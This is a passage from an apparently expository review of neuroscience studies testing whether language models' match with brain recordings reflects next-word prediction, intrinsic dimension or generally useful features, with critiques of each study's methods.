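Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended this to six language models, using the 20-hour story recordings from the scaling study and the Podcast ECoG dataset. They propose that how well a layer matches brain responses depends on how rich its features are. They measure this richness by the layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which its activations vary, allowing for curves. A coiled wire takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number is enough to locate any point along it.

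Across the layers of the six models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. For surprisal, the correlations with brain score were −0.63 and −0.31, where −1 would mean that better word prediction always went with a higher brain score. When the researchers put both measures into one regression for the fMRI data, along with three speech models, surprisal no longer had any effect.

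These results count against the idea that the brain represents next-word predictions the way a language model does. But they are weaker evidence about the 2021 correlation, which compares whole models by their best layers. The last layer has to prepare a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a brain could predict words without using a similar format. It might also predict meanings rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but object that such a loose theory of prediction rules out almost nothing.

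Intrinsic dimension has the same weakness as word prediction, because both only correlate with the brain score. Anything else that peaks in the middle layers would also correlate closely with that score. Cheng and colleagues also trained models directly on brain data, which increased both the intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning in the models. This shows that making a model more brain-like enriches its features. To show that richer features make a model more brain-like, they would have to change the features and then measure the brain score.

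### Tuning and scrambling GPT-2

Researchers can change a model to separate causes that always occur together in existing models. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (Merlin and Toneva, 2022, later revised) tried this with three versions of GPT-2. The paper used fMRI recordings of eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time.

They made two changes. In "stimulus-tuning", they trained the model further on three quarters of the chapter and tested it on the remaining quarter. This improved its word prediction, and its brain scores in language areas also tended to rise. In "scrambling", they shuffled the words in each 20-word stretch before giving it to the model. This keeps the same words but makes the next word harder to predict and destroys the meaning that comes from word order.

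They combined the two changes into a single comparison, where B is a model's brain score:

residual = [B(tuned) − B(tuned, scrambled)] − [B(original) − B(original, scrambled)]

Suppose scrambling lowers the original model's brain score from 0.10 to 0.07 and the tuned model's from 0.12 to 0.07. The losses are 0.03 and 0.05, so the residual is 0.02. Merlin and Toneva stopped the tuning at a point where scrambling harmed both models' word prediction by about the same amount. If brain scores depend linearly on word prediction, it contributes equally to both losses and cancels out. Information about individual words should also cancel, since scrambling does not change which words the model receives. The remaining 0.02 would have to come from something else, such as how words combine into phrases.

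They found a positive residual in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus with all three models, but the evidence is weak. The result for the inferior frontal gyrus (p = 0.027) was no longer significant after they corrected for testing several regions. With only eight regions and eight people, even a one-sided version of their test can stay significant after this correction only if the residual is positive in every participant. The effect was also smallest in the largest of the three models.

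The method also depends on the straight-line assumption. In their data, Merlin and Toneva found a correlation of 0.61 between brain score and word prediction when they measured prediction by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, and 0.67 when they used perplexity. Both figures are consistent with the 2021 finding that brain score and word prediction are related. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variance, so the subtraction may not remove the whole effect of word prediction.

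Brain score cannot be exactly linear in both cross-entropy and perplexity, because perplexity is an exponential function of cross-entropy. Suppose scrambling raises the tuned model's cross-entropy from 3.0 to 3.5 and the original's from 4.0 to 4.5, in natural-log units. Both increases are 0.5, but perplexity rises by 13 in the tuned model and by 35 in the original. If brain score followed perplexity, scrambling would lower the original model's score more, and the residual would be too low. Wrongly assuming that brain score is linear in cross-entropy would therefore not produce a positive residual in this case, though it might if the true relationship followed a different curve.

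In the same experiment, the tuned model with scrambled input still predicted words better than the original model with normal input, but it had a lower brain score. Brain score therefore cannot depend on word prediction alone. Merlin and Toneva also cite work by Aw and Toneva, who trained language models to summarise stories and found that the models' match with the brain improved while their word prediction did not.

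None of this tests whether training a model to predict words is a good way to make it brain-like. GPT-2 learned entirely by predicting the next word, and the tuning used the same task. Merlin and Toneva acknowledge that they controlled for how well a model predicts words, but not for the effect of having learned to predict them.

### Making a model match the brain poorly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove language models' match with the brain while keeping their language ability. They started with BERT, a small GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The brain data came from the Harry Potter recordings and from six people who read stories from a radio programme.

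During training, an extra layer on top of the model learned to predict the participant's brain responses from the model's activations. A technique called gradient reversal adjusted the model itself in the opposite direction, so that its activations became less useful to the extra layer. Training also continued on the model's original task of predicting words, which for BERT means filling in missing ones.

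A control model went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in random order, so the text and the brain responses no longer matched. The researchers kept only pairs in which the altered model had a significantly lower brain score than the control but did not differ significantly from it in word prediction. For BERT on the Harry Potter data, six of the eight participants met this condition.

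The altered models show that a model can lose much of its match with the brain and still predict words about as well as before, so good word prediction is not sufficient for a high brain score. The researchers selected the pairs for this pattern, so we can't infer from them how common it is, but a few clear cases are enough to show that it is possible. A small loss of word prediction could still go undetected.

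This does not refute the 2021 correlation. Models that learn only to predict words may still tend to develop brain-like features, even if researchers can remove those features afterwards. Similarly, height and weight are correlated even though a person can lose weight without becoming shorter.

Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets that measure knowledge of grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. The altered models did worse than the controls overall, and the difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference was not quite significant on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and the results on the radio stories were inconsistent, which Merlin and Toneva attribute to the weaker removal of brain information. Averaged over all models and recordings, the losses were largest for grammar and meaning, but they were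 not significant in any single area of language.

These losses fit the proposal that generally useful features explain the match between models and brains. The training removed information that predicts brain responses and also information that helps with many language tasks, but word prediction barely changed. This pattern would be surprising if the brain score reflected only word prediction, or only artefacts such as a sentence's position.

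Merlin and Toneva go further and conclude that a model must match the brain to be good at language. Their control is not strict enough to establish this. The reversed training can remove information that predicts real brain responses, but the control uses randomly ordered responses, which a model can barely predict. The altered model may therefore have changed more than the control and suffered more general damage. A better control would remove an equally predictable signal mostly unrelated to language, such as one based on word length. If that did less harm, there would be stronger evidence that the model needs brain-related information.

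They also trained versions of the models to match the brain better. These versions did better than the controls on the language tests for all three models and both sets of recordings. They also did better than the original models, which had no extra training, in most cases but not all. Some of their advantage over the controls may therefore come from damage to the controls.

### Brain activity before a word

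Whether the brain predicts words is a separate question from the correlation across models, and researchers can test it more directly. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used the recordings of nine people in the Podcast ECoG dataset. A word's GloVe vector predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say the word. When GPT-2 guessed the next word wrongly, activity before the word reflected the wrong guess, while activity afterwards reflected the word people heard. The researchers concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word, but left open whether it learns language this way.

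A simpler explanation is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression that receives the vector for "Holmes" can predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener predicts nothing. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot anticipate anything. The vector of the coming word still predicted the earlier sound, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. The same happened with the podcast from the 2022 study. Neither removing repeated word pairs, as Goldstein and colleagues had done, nor removing the previous word's information from each vector eliminated the effect. The same explanation may cover GPT-2's wrong guesses, because GPT-2 bases each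 guess on the words the listener has just heard.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested whether brain activity before a word resembles the response to that word. They used the same podcast recordings and 10 hours of MEG from each of three people. A regression fitted to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began could not predict activity before the word, except in a short window just before it began. Adding the vectors of future words did not help predict the response to the current word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, had reported such a benefit in fMRI recordings of 304 people. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that fMRI, which is slower, may pick up expectations about general meaning instead of specific words. Their test could miss predictions that the brain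 represents differently from words it has heard.

Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that the brain predicts language. But the known effects of predictability on reading times and brain responses occur after the word appears, so they could also reflect the effort of fitting it into the sentence. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), Antonello argues that regressions from word vectors to brain activity cannot show on their own whether the brain predicts words, and calls for experiments that test causes directly.
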